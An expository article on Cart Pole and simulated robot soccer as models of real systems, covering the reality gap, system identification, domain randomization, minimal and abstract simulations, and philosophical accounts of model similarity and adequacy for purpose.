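# Cart Pole and simulated robot soccer as models of the real thing

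## The two simulated tasks and what they could be models of

Cart Pole and simulated robot soccer are two long-standing test tasks for programs that learn to control things. In Cart Pole, a small simulation, the program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole standing upright on it. Simulated robot soccer is a family of simulations in which teams of software players play soccer. Researchers use both tasks to develop and compare learning methods, partly because a program can fail many times in simulation without damaging equipment. Both tasks are named after something physical, and people can easily assume that a result in the simulation also holds for the real machine or game. How safe that assumption is depends on what the simulation represents and what someone wants to use it for.

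### Cart Pole as a player meets it

At each step, the player, usually a program, receives four numbers: the cart's position, its velocity, the pole's angle from the vertical, and the speed at which that angle is changing. The player must then push the cart left or right. Every push has the same strength and the player can't choose to do nothing, so even an expert keeps the pole up by constantly making small pushes in opposite directions.

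Most researchers know the task from Gym, a collection of test tasks that the AI company OpenAI released in 2016. In Gym's *Cart Pole*, an attempt (an "episode") ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees to either side or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. Each step earns one point, including the one on which the player fails. The Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, the reference page from the nonprofit that maintains Gym's successor, also lists a limit of 500 steps (200 in an older version), after which the episode stops even if the pole is still standing. A simulated second has fifty steps, so a perfect score of 500 means balancing the pole for ten simulated seconds. All four numbers start at random values between −0.05 and 0.05. The angle is in radians, so the pole starts within about three degrees of upright.

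The score is the same whether the pole rocks at eleven degrees or stands still, and whether the cart is in the middle or about to run out of room. The cart's limit of 2.4 units is the point at which its centre reaches the edge of the display.

### Learning from reward

Cart Pole is a common first exercise in reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. The Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage*, a beginner's guide that opens with Cart Pole, describes the process as a loop. The learning program, or agent, observes the current situation and picks an action. The environment, here the simulated cart and pole, returns a new situation and a reward, and the loop repeats until the episode ends.

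The rule that turns what the agent observes into an action is its policy. One could write a policy for Cart Pole by hand: push right whenever the pole leans right, and left whenever it leans left. This typically works for a few dozen steps and then fails, because the rule ignores speed. It goes on pushing after the pole has begun to swing back, and the swings grow. A better policy weighs all four numbers, for example by pushing right whenever

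w₁x + w₂v + w₃θ + w₄ω > 0

where x and v are the cart's position and velocity, θ and ω are the pole's angle and angular velocity, and the w's are fixed weights. With well-chosen weights this rule keeps the pole up for the full 500 steps. Learning a policy of this shape means finding four suitable numbers. A policy in the form of a neural network has many more of them, often thousands or millions, but the job is the same.

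The agent aims to maximize the expected total reward, E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T], where T is the step on which the episode ends. Every step in Cart Pole gives one point, so the sum is T, and the agent is maximizing its average survival time up to the cap. This is hard to learn because of credit assignment. A good push and a bad push both earn one point at the time, and the fall that a bad push causes may come many steps later.

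A policy trained this way has only been run in simulation. Engineers call it zero-shot transfer when they run the policy on a physical robot without further training.

### From a broom to a benchmark

The Cart Pole task began with a real broom, which Bernard Widrow, an electrical engineer at Stanford, trained an early neural network to balance on a movable cart. According to Mind Matters' *A Pioneer Ahead of His Time* (2026), a light shove at the top of the broom made the cart move back and forth, less each time, until the broom was steady again. Stanford University's *Publications of Bernard Widrow* dates Widrow's paper with F. W. Smith on pattern-recognizing control systems to 1964. Their network learned by copying a teacher that could already balance the broom, so this was not yet reinforcement learning.

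In 1968, Donald Michie and R. A. Chambers described BOXES, a program that learned to balance a simulated pole on a cart without a teacher. Its only feedback was a signal that the pole had fallen or the cart had hit the end of its track. BOXES divided the possible situations into compartments and kept a separate choice of push for each. After a failure, it gave the heaviest penalties to the compartments it had passed through last. After about 600 attempts, it could keep the pole up for 72,000 steps.

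Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, used two simple neuron-like units. One chose the pushes, and the other learned to estimate how close the system was to failure, so the first unit got useful feedback well before the pole fell. Within its first hundred attempts, the program passed 60,000 steps, more than a hundred times the length of Gym's longest allowed episode.

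All of this work was done in simulation. Jervis and Fallside (1992), in *Pole Balancing on a Real Rig Using a Reinforcement Learning Controller*, tested the 1983 controller on a physical pendulum. As far as they knew, no one had applied reinforcement learning to one in real time before. The controller learned, and the computing load was manageable, but learning tuned only some of its settings, and Jervis and Fallside had to choose the rest carefully. They concluded that controllers of this kind suited small problems that other methods would probably handle better.

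Gym then let anyone run the task with a few lines of code. The Farama Foundation's current *Cart Pole* traces the simulation to the 1983 paper, puts the cart on a frictionless track and sets the threshold for success at 475 points. Gym gives a reward for each step survived, whereas the 1983 program received no signal until it failed. Gym also leaves out perception by supplying the four numbers exactly. By contrast, Stanford University's list includes a 1988 broom balancer "with visual inputs", by V. V. Tolat and Widrow.

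### A family of soccer simulations

Simulated soccer is younger and much less uniform than Cart Pole. RoboCup, a yearly robot competition first held in 1997, has run simulated leagues alongside physical ones from the start. Its founders hope the competition will lead to a team of humanoid robots that can beat the human world champions by the middle of this century.

In RoboCup's 2D league, the players are discs on a flat field. Each runs its own program on partial and noisy information, and matches depend largely on positioning, passing and teamwork. The 3D league began in 2004 and moved to humanoid bodies in 2007. Its teams must control the players' joints, so they need a reliable walk and a way to get up after a fall before tactics matter much.

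Google Research Football, released in 2019, resembles a soccer video game. The agent picks moves such as a pass, a shot or a sprint, and the game engine controls the leg movements. Other researchers have put jointed players into a general-purpose physics engine, a program that computes forces and contacts, and trained policies to drive the joints directly. Some of them, including a Google DeepMind team working with small humanoids, aimed to transfer the trained policy to physical robots.

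The claim that a policy works in simulated soccer is incomplete unless it specifies the task, because different tasks simulate different parts of the game. A policy can win at Google Research Football without learning to keep a player balanced, while a policy that can make a simulated robot get up, turn and shoot in a physics engine may never have been trained with teammates.

### Two gaps

Arguments about these simulations often treat two gaps as one. The first is the reality gap, the difference between how a policy behaves in simulation and on a physical machine doing the same task. For Cart Pole, that machine is a laboratory rig with a rail, a motor and sensors, and for soccer with jointed players, it is a robot built like the simulated ones, on a pitch of the same size.

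The machine's task also differs from the human activity it is named after. Someone balancing a broom on a fingertip watches the top of the broom, moves the hand in every direction and can walk to follow it, whereas a cart on a rail moves only along a line. A soccer robot might match its simulation in every joint and still play one against one on a pitch a few metres long.

Closing the reality gap does not bring a simulation closer to the human game, or vice versa. A flawless simulation of two small humanoids would eliminate the reality gap but be no closer to the human game. The discs in the 2D league don't simulate any existing robot, so there is hardly a reality gap to measure, yet the league's passing and marking could in principle resemble human play. An engineer can measure the reality gap by running the policy on the robot and comparing the results. Nobody has an equally simple test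 for the distance to the human game, and disagreements about it are often about which parts of soccer matter.

Zero-shot transfer carries over a finished policy from simulation. Jervis and Fallside instead carried over a learning method. Their controller learned afresh on the rig, so its success is no evidence that a policy trained in simulation would have worked there. Sometimes only a general finding is carried over, such as that one algorithm learns faster than another, or that agents tend to find loopholes in a carelessly written reward. Such a finding might hold even if the simulated physics are too inaccurate for any particular policy to transfer, but it might also be an accident of the simulation in which it first appeared.

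### What Cart Pole could be a model of

In philosophy of science, a model's target is the real system or activity it is meant to represent. The target of simulated soccer could be a robot match or a human one, but Cart Pole's target is harder to identify.

Taken literally, Cart Pole is a model of a laboratory rig. Its equations describe one, and many engineering departments have one. Yet few people who run Cart Pole ever check it against a rig. An episode can end because the cart reaches the edge of the display, which is a sign of how little the hardware now matters to the task.

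More ambitiously, Cart Pole could be a model of unstable machines in general. Green, in *Equations of Motion for the Cart and Pole Control Task*, quotes Lundberg and Barton, who value the inverted pendulum as a laboratory representation of "an unstable mechanical system" and note its use as a model of rockets just after launch. A standing pole that leans will lean further unless something moves the base back underneath it. A rocket leaving the pad is unstable in the same way, because it is moving too slowly for the air to steady it. In the 1980s researchers also used the cart and pole to test learning strategies for controlling the attitude of satellites, though a satellite does not look like a cart or a pole. If the target is this whole class of machines, the quirks of any one rig do not matter much. The class excludes many small wheeled robots, which stop when the control signal does.

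Cart Pole may instead have no target outside itself. Barto and colleagues argued in 1983 that the learning problems facing a single unit inside a network are at least as hard as their version of pole balancing. They were using the pole as a measure of difficulty, and it could serve that purpose even if it didn't behave like a real one. *A cartpole experiment benchmark for trainable controllers* (Geva and Sitte, 1993) likewise describes the problem as one often used to demonstrate neural network learning. Most present-day use seems closer to this than to rocketry, since a student or researcher runs Cart Pole to see whether the learning code works at all.

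Michael Weisberg's *Simulation and Similarity* (2013), a philosophical study of modelling, allows for all of these answers. In Weisberg's account, some models have a specific target and others a generalized one. A few have none, like the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, which people study for its own sake. The modeller's intentions, rather than the equations, determine which kind a model is. These intentions include which parts of the model are meant to correspond to anything and how close the match has to be. The same code can therefore be a model of a rig in one laboratory and have no target in another.

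### Similarity and adequacy for a purpose

Where there is a target, one can ask how similar the model is to it. Weisberg's answer starts from lists of features. Let M be the features of the model and T those of the target, and let f give any set of features a weight according to their importance. Leaving aside a distinction that Weisberg draws between a system's properties and the mechanisms behind them, the similarity of the two is

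S = f(M ∩ T) / [f(M ∩ T) + α·f(M − T) + β·f(T − M)]

The numerator counts what the model and target share. The denominator adds what only the model has and what only the target has, with α and β setting the weight of each kind of mismatch. S runs from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (no mismatch among those someone chose to count).

Suppose Cart Pole and a rig share three features: a leaning pole falls further, moving the cart under it rights it, and the cart has limited room. Two features are found only in the simulation (pushes of a single strength, a cut-off at 12 degrees) and three only in the rig (friction in the rail, noise in the sensors, a delay in the motor). If every feature counts equally and α and β are both 1, S is 3/8. S can change even when the simulation stays the same. A lecturer who only wants to demonstrate instability can reasonably set α and β to zero, which raises S to 1.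 An engineer about to run a policy on the rig might keep α at 1 and double β, which lowers S to 3/11, or about 0.27.

With that flexibility, how similar a model is judged to be depends mostly on who picks the features and the weights. Wendy Parker, a philosopher known for work on climate models, objected in 2015 that the account explains how scientists rank models by similarity, when we want to know which similarities a particular job requires. Parker's "Model Evaluation: An Adequacy-for-Purpose View" (2020) proposes judging a model by whether it is good enough for a stated purpose. That depends on the target, who is using the model, their method and the circumstances.

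On this view, more fidelity, meaning a closer match to the target in the respects that matter for the purpose, is worth having only as far as the purpose needs it, and extra physical detail can do harm. A simulation that computed every flex of the rail but ran slower than real time would be useless to an agent that needs millions of steps to learn. Cart Pole is adequate for catching a gross bug in new learning code, because code that cannot balance this pole almost certainly has something wrong with it. Measurements on a given rig are needed to tell whether Cart Pole is also adequate for predicting how long a given policy will keep that rig upright. Parker's approach takes some discipline, since almost any model is adequate for something and one can always find the purpose afterwards. When thousands of people use a benchmark for different ends, each claim about its adequacy has to state the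 purpose.

People disagree about what these tasks model and what the models are good for. One view is that accurate physics, with noise added during training, makes a simulation a good stand-in for the physical machine. Another is that a crude simulation is enough for deciding what to do, as long as something else controls the motors and balance. Sceptics think a high score on Cart Pole or simulated soccer is evidence of little beyond skill at the benchmark.

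## The view that accurate physics and added noise make simulation a good stand-in

Some robotics engineers treat the reality gap as a defect they can shrink. They think a policy fails on the real robot for specific reasons, such as simulated motors that are too strong or a simulated floor that grips too well. Engineers can measure some of these errors and correct the simulation. They can vary whatever they can't measure well, so that the policy doesn't rely on one exact value. If the real robot falls within the range of simulated robots that the policy has learned to control, zero-shot transfer should work.

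On this view, Gym's frictionless Cart Pole is incomplete rather than misguided. Anyone who wants a controller for a laboratory rig can measure the rail's friction and the motor's delay and add both to the simulation. Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues at Google DeepMind took this approach to soccer with small humanoid robots. In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), they trained a policy in simulation to play one against one and ran it on real robots without further training. They concluded that a handful of techniques can narrow the gap between simulation and reality enough for this to work, as others had found with legged robots.

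### RoboCup replaces its simulator

RoboCup's 3D league ran for years on SimSpark, a simulator from the early 2000s in which teams controlled simulated Naos (a small commercial humanoid) joint by joint. Even with that level of detail, a walk learned in SimSpark was not easy to transfer to a real Nao. Klaus Dorer, a member of the league's executive committee, explained why in Robohub's *Tackling the 3D Simulation League* (2025), an interview with him and Stefan Glaser, who was building a successor to SimSpark. The simulator had to handle 22 players at once on the computers of its day, so its developers compromised on the physics. For example, a SimSpark player could step hard on the ground without immediately falling, while a real robot is more likely to fall. Learning can make such an error worse, because training doesn't push a program to step lightly if stamping carries no penalty.

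Glaser started the new simulator at Easter 2025 and built it on MuJoCo, a physics engine that Google DeepMind bought and released as open-source software. MuJoCo also gave the league a widely used format for describing robots, so teams could load existing models of many real machines. Few people elsewhere in RoboCup had adopted SimSpark, which had its own formats. In the new simulator a player can control a motor by speed, force or position, which is closer to real hardware. Dorer said that in early experiments the robot collapsed exactly as a real one would. Glaser hoped that simulation teams could try their walks on hardware, and that hardware teams could practise tactics in simulation without setting up two sides of real robots.

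RoboCup's rules (2026) approved the new simulator for that year's main competition, with seven players a side and two robot models, the T1 and the K1. The rules also forbid unnatural behaviour that exploits weaknesses in the simulation, so the organizers presumably expect some weaknesses to remain. RoboCup's call for participation ruled out SimSpark matches at the event and reported a demonstration in which a behaviour from Isaac Sim, an NVIDIA simulator, worked without further training both in the new simulator and on a real T1.

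Teams have moved behaviours both ways between simulated and real robots. *The magmaOffenburg 2026 RoboCup 3D Simulation Team* (Benz, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes how Dorer and Glaser's team entered an October 2025 tournament with a walk that a sister team had trained for its real T1. Bahia RT, a Brazilian team whose members help develop the simulator, used it to train walks and kicks for a real T1, according to the team's *Software Survey 2026* (2026). Bahia RT's *Our competitions* lists a 2026 innovation award from RoboCup's humanoid league for the team's work on transfer.

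This is encouraging, but a walk that works in two simulators and on a robot may just tolerate the differences between them, in which case its success is weak evidence that either simulator is accurate. In 2025 Glaser was still asking for volunteers to help set the physics parameters by experiment, and said the ball needed work.

### Measuring the motors

Haarnoja and colleagues used the Robotis OP3, a robot that is 51 centimetres tall, weighs 3.5 kilograms and has 20 motorized joints. It played on a pitch five metres by four, where motion-capture cameras supplied the positions of the ball and both players.

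The team began with system identification, which means measuring a real machine and setting the simulation's parameters to match. They attached a known load to a motor, drove it back and forth at varying frequencies and recorded the joint's angle. They then searched for settings that made the simulated motor move the same way. A common way to write such a search is

φ* = argmin_φ Σₜ [qₜ − q̂ₜ(φ)]²

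where qₜ is the real joint's angle at time t, and q̂ₜ(φ) is the angle that the simulated joint reaches under the same signal when the motor has parameters φ. In this case φ held five numbers. The fit gave a maximum torque of 4.1 newton-metres, a damping of 1.084, a friction of 0.03, an armature (the inertia of the motor's own moving parts) of 0.045 and a gain of 21.1. The gain sets how hard the motor pushes for each radian by which the joint misses its target.

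Even with these values, the simulated motor worked differently from the real one. It delivered whatever torque the controller commanded, whereas the real servo controls voltage. The team thinks this did little harm because the policy never set the torque directly. Instead, the policy set a target angle for each joint forty times a second, and a fast feedback loop drove the joint towards that angle.

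If a cable on the real robot pulls on a joint with 0.2 newton-metres of torque that the simulation leaves out, a joint with a gain of 21.1 settles about half a degree off target. If the policy set the torque directly, the same pull could move the joint roughly ten degrees within a second. The team tried controlling the motors' current directly, and zero-shot transfer failed. The accuracy needed in the motor model therefore depended on what the policy controlled.

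### Training on many simulated robots

Measurement leaves some errors behind, and two robots of the same model differ through wear. Domain randomization deals with this by varying the simulation's parameters during training. If each episode draws its parameters φ from a distribution p, the agent looks for the policy π that maximizes

J(π) = E_{φ∼p} [ E_{π,φ} [ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ) ] ]

The inner expectation is the expected total reward in one version of the simulation, which is what reinforcement learning usually maximizes. The discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The outer expectation averages over all the versions. In Cart Pole, this would mean drawing a new pole length and rail friction at the start of each attempt and training for the best average survival time. The policy isn't given these values, so it has to balance the pole reasonably well for all of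 them or infer them from how the pole moves.

Haarnoja and colleagues varied only a few things:

| What varied | Range | How often it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Floor friction | 0.5 to 1.0 | Every episode |
| Error in the joint angles | Up to 2.9° either way | Every episode |
| Orientation of the motion sensor | Up to 2° | Every episode |
| Position of the motion sensor | Up to 5 mm | Every episode |
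| Extra mass on the torso | Up to 0.5 kg | Every episode |
| Delay in the observations | 10 to 50 ms | Every episode |
| Shoves to the torso, each lasting 0.05 to 0.15 s | Random point on the torso | Every 1 to 3 s |

The extra mass could reach a seventh of the robot's weight. With the longest delay, the policy acted on information two control steps old. To help with delays and missing readings, the policy received the last five readings from the robot's own sensors, covering an eighth of a second.

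When the team trained policies without randomization or shoves, the real robots fell every step or two and could not score, so the measured motor parameters were not enough on their own. Because the team removed randomization and shoves together, their separate effects can't be determined from this comparison, although the team reports that the shoves substantially improved transfer.

### Learning to play, and learning restraint

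The policy learned the game in two stages, because agents that started with the full game either rolled around on the ground or stood still. In the first stage, the team trained one policy to get up and another to score against an opponent that fell over almost at once. In the second, a new policy learned to play complete matches while staying close to whichever of the two skills suited the moment. When the robot was upright, for instance, training pushed the new policy to maximize

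(1 − λ)·E[Q(s, a)] − λ·KL(π ‖ π_soccer)

Q(s, a) estimates the total reward that will follow from taking action a in situation s. The KL term measures how far the new policy π departs from the soccer skill. While the new policy was doing badly, the weight λ rose towards 1, so the policy mostly copied the skill. Once its expected reward passed a set threshold, λ fell to 0 and the policy could improve on what it had copied. It played against earlier versions of itself, which the team drew only from the first quarter of the saved versions so that the opposition improved slowly.

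Several parts of the method restrict the robot's movement instead of improving the simulation. A filter smoothed the policy's commands by mixing 20 percent of each new command with 80 percent of the last filtered one. The team limited how far each joint could move, penalized high torque at the knees after gears had broken, and rewarded an upright torso because leaning forward was faster but made real robots fall. These measures steer the policy away from the violent movements that are likely to be hardest to simulate. Accurate physics and added noise therefore don't explain all of the success, since some of it came from training behaviour that was easier to transfer.

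### Correcting the simulator with data from the robot

After measuring the motors, Haarnoja and colleagues collected no more robot data for training, though they suggested that more could help. Two earlier projects on real Naos had built their method around such data. In 2013, Alon Farchy and colleagues ran a walk on the robot, recorded how its joints responded to commands, and adjusted the simulation so that its joints responded the same way. They then improved the walk in the corrected simulation, tried it on the robot and repeated the cycle. As Haarnoja and colleagues point out, Farchy's team was tuning the parameters of a hand-designed walk, a smaller job than learning to control every joint from scratch.

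In 2017, Josiah Hanna and Peter Stone refined the idea as grounded action transformation. They left the simulator's physics alone and changed the commands going into it. Their method learns two models. One, f_real, uses recordings from the robot to predict the state that follows when the robot takes action a in state s. The other, f_sim⁻¹, works backwards in the simulator, from a desired next state to the action that produces it. Whenever the policy chooses a, the simulator carries out a replacement:

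â = f_sim⁻¹(s, f_real(s, a))

Suppose the policy commands a knee to bend ten degrees, but the robot's worn motor would bend it only eight. The first model predicts eight, the second finds the command that bends the simulated knee by eight, and the simulator executes that command. The policy then learns in a simulation where its commands have roughly the effects they would have on the robot. Hanna and Stone used this method to learn a faster walk than the hand-coded one they started with.

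This method can correct an error that nobody has identified, because the recordings capture its effect whatever the cause. But recordings of a slow walk contain little information about how the joints behave in a fast one, so each improvement takes the policy further from the data used to make the correction. Both projects were therefore meant to return to the robot for new recordings. Collecting them is fairly safe with a walking Nao, but a robot learning to get up or kick at full stretch may break in the process.

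### Errors that nobody varied

Critics of randomization object that it protects a policy only against errors in quantities that someone thought to vary. In the DeepMind work, for example, Haarnoja and colleagues mention battery state as a difference that randomization should help with, but they did not vary motor strength and they treated the simulated motors as ideal. The real robots were very sensitive to battery level, which limited play to between five and ten minutes per charge.

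Varying everything over wide ranges is not a good answer either, because it can make the agent too cautious. A fast gait might earn 10 points per episode when the floor friction is above 0.6 and nothing on slicker floors, where the robot falls, while a careful shuffle earns 6 points on any floor. If training draws friction evenly from 0.5 to 1.0, a fifth of the floors are too slick, so the fast gait averages 8 points and the agent learns to use it. Widening the range to 0.2 to 1.0 makes half the floors too slick, so the fast gait averages 5 points and the agent learns to shuffle. On a real floor with a friction of 0.8, the robot then earns 6 points instead of 10.

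A high average in the formula also doesn't rule out rare failures. With the narrower range, the winning gait still falls on one floor in five.

People who favour this approach accept both problems. Haarnoja and colleagues kept their list of randomized properties short because they expected too much randomization to produce a conservative policy. In effect, they measure first and randomize only what remains uncertain. Shoves during training also cover some of the unknown errors, because a robot that has learned to recover its balance can do so whether a push or an unmodelled joint caused the stumble. That seems right for errors that upset balance, but shoves help much less with errors about where the ball will go.

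Memory also helps against timidity. If recent observations let the policy tell a slick floor from a good one, it can shuffle on the slick floor and run on the good one, which in the example averages 8 points even over the wide range. In *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave their policy a full second of past observations and trained part of the network to estimate hidden quantities from them, including the robot's randomized mass and the ball's true position. When they added that part only after training the policy, its estimates of the ball's position were no better than the raw camera readings.

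### How newer soccer robots have changed the recipe

The DeepMind robots got the ball's position from motion capture. Wang and colleagues wanted a T1, which is about 1.2 metres tall and weighs 30 kilograms, to find the ball with its own camera, so they applied system identification to seeing. They recorded about an hour of a T1 watching a moving ball and compared its estimates with motion-capture positions. From this they built a simulated camera whose error in locating the ball had a standard deviation of

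σ = 0.149 + 0.124d

metres, where d is the distance to the ball. That is about 27 centimetres at one metre and 77 at five. The simulated camera also reported the ball's position about 116 milliseconds late on average, and missed the ball a tenth of the time even when it was in view and within seven metres. Later recordings of the trained policy showed errors that grew with distance in much the same way but were slightly smaller, perhaps because the learned gait shook the camera less.

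The same project illustrates measuring before randomizing. Wang and colleagues varied motor stiffness and damping by only 5 percent either way, but let foot friction and the ball's bounciness range from 0 to 1. Friction and bounce depend on the ground, which changes from venue to venue, while the robot's motors stay the same.

*Learning Agile Striker Skills for Humanoid Soccer Robots from Noisy Sensory Input* (2025) also relies heavily on realistic sensor noise in training. One policy learns to chase the ball and then to kick it, a second learns by copying the first, and a final stage adapts the second policy to imperfect perception. Removing either the noise model or the final stage made the results worse.

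In *Learning Soccer Shooting Skills for Humanoid Robots*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) worked on simulating the ball, the part that Glaser had said still needed refining in RoboCup's simulator. They dropped and rolled a real ball on hard ground and on a soccer field, then adjusted friction, bounce and damping until the simulated ball followed the same paths. They split the simulated training equally between the two surfaces and added some random variation around the measured values. They also added noise to the observed positions of the ball and goal, increasing it with distance and speed.

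Unlike the DeepMind team, they then removed the ball measurements and the observation noise one at a time and tested each version on a Unitree G1, another commercial humanoid. The robot scored on 83 percent of its shots with both, 57 percent without the ball measurements, and 48 percent without the observation noise.

Three quarters of the benefit of measuring the ball came on grass, where goals fell from 36 in 45 attempts to 18 without the measurements. On hard ground they fell only from 39 to 33, which could be chance. This is good evidence that measurement and noise serve different purposes. The measurements also apply only to specific conditions, since the team needed separate values for each surface and might need new ones for a different ball.

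Researchers also add recordings of human movement to training. Wang and colleagues rewarded motion that resembled 76 seconds of human walking and turning and 30 seconds of kicking with the inside of the foot. Without this, the policy could earn high rewards in simulation with physically implausible movements. In *Playing Soccer Like Humans Do*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the policy's whole range of movement from about two and a half hours of human soccer motion. They first discarded any recorded movement that a simulated robot couldn't follow within the real motors' torque limits. Like the knee penalty in the DeepMind recipe, human examples keep the policy away from movements that only work in simulation. Shao and colleagues could then describe their randomization as lightweight, although they still relied on motion capture to locate the ball.

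Some teams now also check a policy in a second simulator before putting it on a robot. In *Locomotion-Grounded Humanoid Soccer* (2026), a G1 learned to kick in NVIDIA's Isaac Lab, and every simulated score came from MuJoCo. Kong and colleagues also used MuJoCo for their simulated tests, after fitting the simulated ball in Isaac Sim. A second simulator can reveal that a policy depends on a quirk of the first, but finding an error that both share, such as the wrong bounce for the ball, still requires a real ball and a real floor.

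## The view that a crude simulation is enough for deciding what to do

The soccer robots described so far learned to control their own joints, so their simulations had to get motors, floors and balls roughly right. Many RoboCup teams already have robots that can walk, kick and find the ball, but they need a better way to decide where the robots should go and when they should shoot. Some researchers think a detailed simulation is mostly unnecessary for learning those decisions. These researchers train in an abstract simulation, a deliberately crude one that models moves and outcomes but not joints, motors or sensors.

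Whether a robot should chase the ball or leave it to a teammate depends on where everyone is and how quickly each robot can get there. How a knee bends affects that choice mainly through walking speed, so a simulation can replace most of the physics of the legs with a single number. *Multi-Robot Collaboration through Reinforcement Learning and Abstract Simulation* (Labiosa and Hanna, 2025) also compares this approach to human planning, citing psychological research in which people planned with simplified mental models of a task. The comparison is limited because a person can bring back a forgotten detail as soon as it matters, whereas a programmer has to decide in advance what the simulation will include.

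### Minimal simulations

The idea goes back at least to the 1990s, when researchers at the University of Sussex used artificial evolution to design robot controllers. Their programs scored a population of small neural networks on a task, made altered copies of the better ones, and repeated this for thousands of generations. That takes far too long on real robots. In 1996, Maja Matarić and Dave Cliff argued that simulation might not save much time, because simulations of more complicated robots would be too slow to run or too hard to build.

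Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, replied that a simulation only has to be right about what a controller relies on. The designer picks a "base set", the few interactions between the robot and its surroundings that the behaviour needs, and models them roughly. Everything else is filler that keeps the simulation running. The designer varies the base set slightly from trial to trial, much as in domain randomization, and varies the filler so much that a controller relying on it will often fail.

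Jakobi tried this on a Khepera, a wheeled robot under six centimetres across. The robot drove down a corridor, passed a lamp on one side, and had to turn towards that side at a T-junction. The simulation used two straight corridors instead of a T-junction. When the robot had gone far enough down the first, the program turned it by 90 degrees and put it in the middle of the second. The main error was behind the robot, where the simulation had a solid wall and the real maze had an opening. Jakobi therefore made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall high in some trials, low in others and random in the rest. A controller that used those readings to choose a direction would get many turns wrong, while one that ignored them could get every turn right.

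The simulation took about 300 lines of code. Evolution took about four hours, compared with an estimated 17 months on a real robot. The resulting controller made the correct turn in all 60 real trials, including 20 in a corridor narrower than any in training. In a second experiment, a robot hanging from a gantry had to use its camera to steer towards a triangle and away from a square under flickering lights. It succeeded in 195 of 200 trials.

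The simulation has to vary from one trial to the next. In earlier work, Jakobi and colleagues added the same level of extra noise to every trial, and evolution produced controllers that used the noise to succeed in simulation and then failed on the robot. Too much variation can also be a problem. For the gantry robot, Jakobi first reused a network design from an earlier project, but repeated runs produced nothing reliable, so he needed a different design.

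In *Blurred vision*, Smith (1998) applied the method to a simple form of soccer, in which a robot with a camera had to find a tennis ball and push it towards a goal. Smith evolved good controllers that behaved the same way in simulation and on the robot only after making enough of the simulation unreliable.

This depends on the designer knowing what to model and what to randomize. Jakobi warned that filler can be hard to spot, and that an overzealous designer could leave out something the task needs. Ben Recht makes a similar complaint about simulators in general in *Reticulating Splines*, a blog post for a graduate course on feedback and learning. Recht mentions a driving study in which a simple, inaccurate car model did as well as a more accurate one, but adds that a model has to be exactly right in certain places and that engineers usually can't know in advance which ones.

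### Two robots and a simple pitch

Labiosa and Hanna wanted to know whether real robots could learn teamwork this way. They used Nao robots, which relied on software from B-Human, a German RoboCup team, to see, work out their positions and walk. The learned policy's inputs were the positions of the ball, the teammate and any opponent relative to the robot. Its output determined how fast the robot walked forwards and sideways, how fast it turned, and whether it kicked or stood still. Both robots used the same neural network and shared one reward.

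They trained this policy in AbstractSim, which treats each robot as a rectangle that moves exactly as instructed, with no legs or momentum. The ball moves off at a consistent speed when a robot touches it, then slows at a fixed rate. AbstractSim runs 30 times as fast as SimRobot, B-Human's detailed simulator, so a day of training gives the robots as much practice as a month in SimRobot.

In the original version of AbstractSim, the agents failed to learn even simple behaviour on their own, let alone teamwork. Labiosa and Hanna changed three things:

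- **Fidelity.** They lowered the robots' walking and turning speeds to match those of a real Nao.
- **Ease of training.** They made the simulated robots about four times their true size, halved the size of the goal, and made kicks instantaneous, although a real Nao takes about a second to kick.
- **Noise.** They made the ball move unpredictably when a robot pushed it by walking into it. They left kicks alone because the Nao kicks precisely.

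They then tested the policy on two tasks. In the basic task, two robots tried to score on an empty field. In the other, a third robot stood still as a defender. Each task had three starting arrangements, with ten attempts from each. Labiosa and Hanna also trained other policies, each with one of the changes undone. The table shows how many attempts ended in a goal.

| Task and start | Full method | Simulated walk too fast | Robots at true size | No noise in ball contact |
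|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic 1 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Basic 2 | 10 | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| Basic 3 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Defender 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Defender 2 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 3 |
| Defender 3 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 0 |

With only ten attempts per cell, the individual figures are rough: the 95 percent confidence interval around 5 out of 10 extends about 40 percentage points either way. The larger differences are still hard to dismiss. On the basic task as a whole, the full method scored in 27 of 30 attempts, but training with robots of the correct size cut that to 10.

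When the robots were trained without ball noise, goals fell from 27 to 13 on the basic task and from 23 to 4 against the defender, although one of the basic task's starts was hardly affected. When pushes are perfectly predictable, a simulated robot can score by walking the ball into the goal, so the agents had little reason to learn to kick, and they kicked only once in all their trials on the real pitch. A real ball comes off a walking Nao's feet in all sorts of directions.

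The noise that Labiosa and Hanna added makes pushing the ball less dependable than kicking it, as it is for a real Nao, though the noise doesn't predict where a pushed ball will go. The robot's choice between pushing and kicking should depend on that difference. This is good evidence that a crude simulation can work if it gets right what matters to the choice.

### Why less realism could help

A policy's result on the robot can be written as

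score on robot = score in simulation − loss in transfer

Most work on the reality gap tries to reduce how much performance a policy loses when it moves from simulation to a real robot. A more realistic simulation can reduce that loss but be harder to learn in. Suppose a policy scores in 90 percent of attempts in a crude simulation and loses 20 percentage points on the robot, so the robot scores in 70 percent. If extra realism cuts the loss to 5 points but the agent reaches only 50 percent in simulation, the robot scores in 45 percent.

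Labiosa and Hanna think that agents facing complicated dynamics learn to play well alone but rarely experience play in which cooperating helps, so they never learn to cooperate. The effect of the kicking delay fits this explanation. When the researchers put the delay back, the agents had trouble learning to kick and pushed the ball instead. In SimRobot, success from one of the basic starts fell from 97 percent to 11 percent.

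Halving the goal makes scoring harder, so it can't have made early learning easier, but it seems to provide a safety margin. If the small goal sits in the middle of the real one, a shot on target in training can drift by up to a quarter of the real goal's width and still go in. The large robots may help in both ways. They reach the ball from further away, which makes early learning easier, and Labiosa and Hanna suggest that agents trained with them also learn to keep their distance from other robots.

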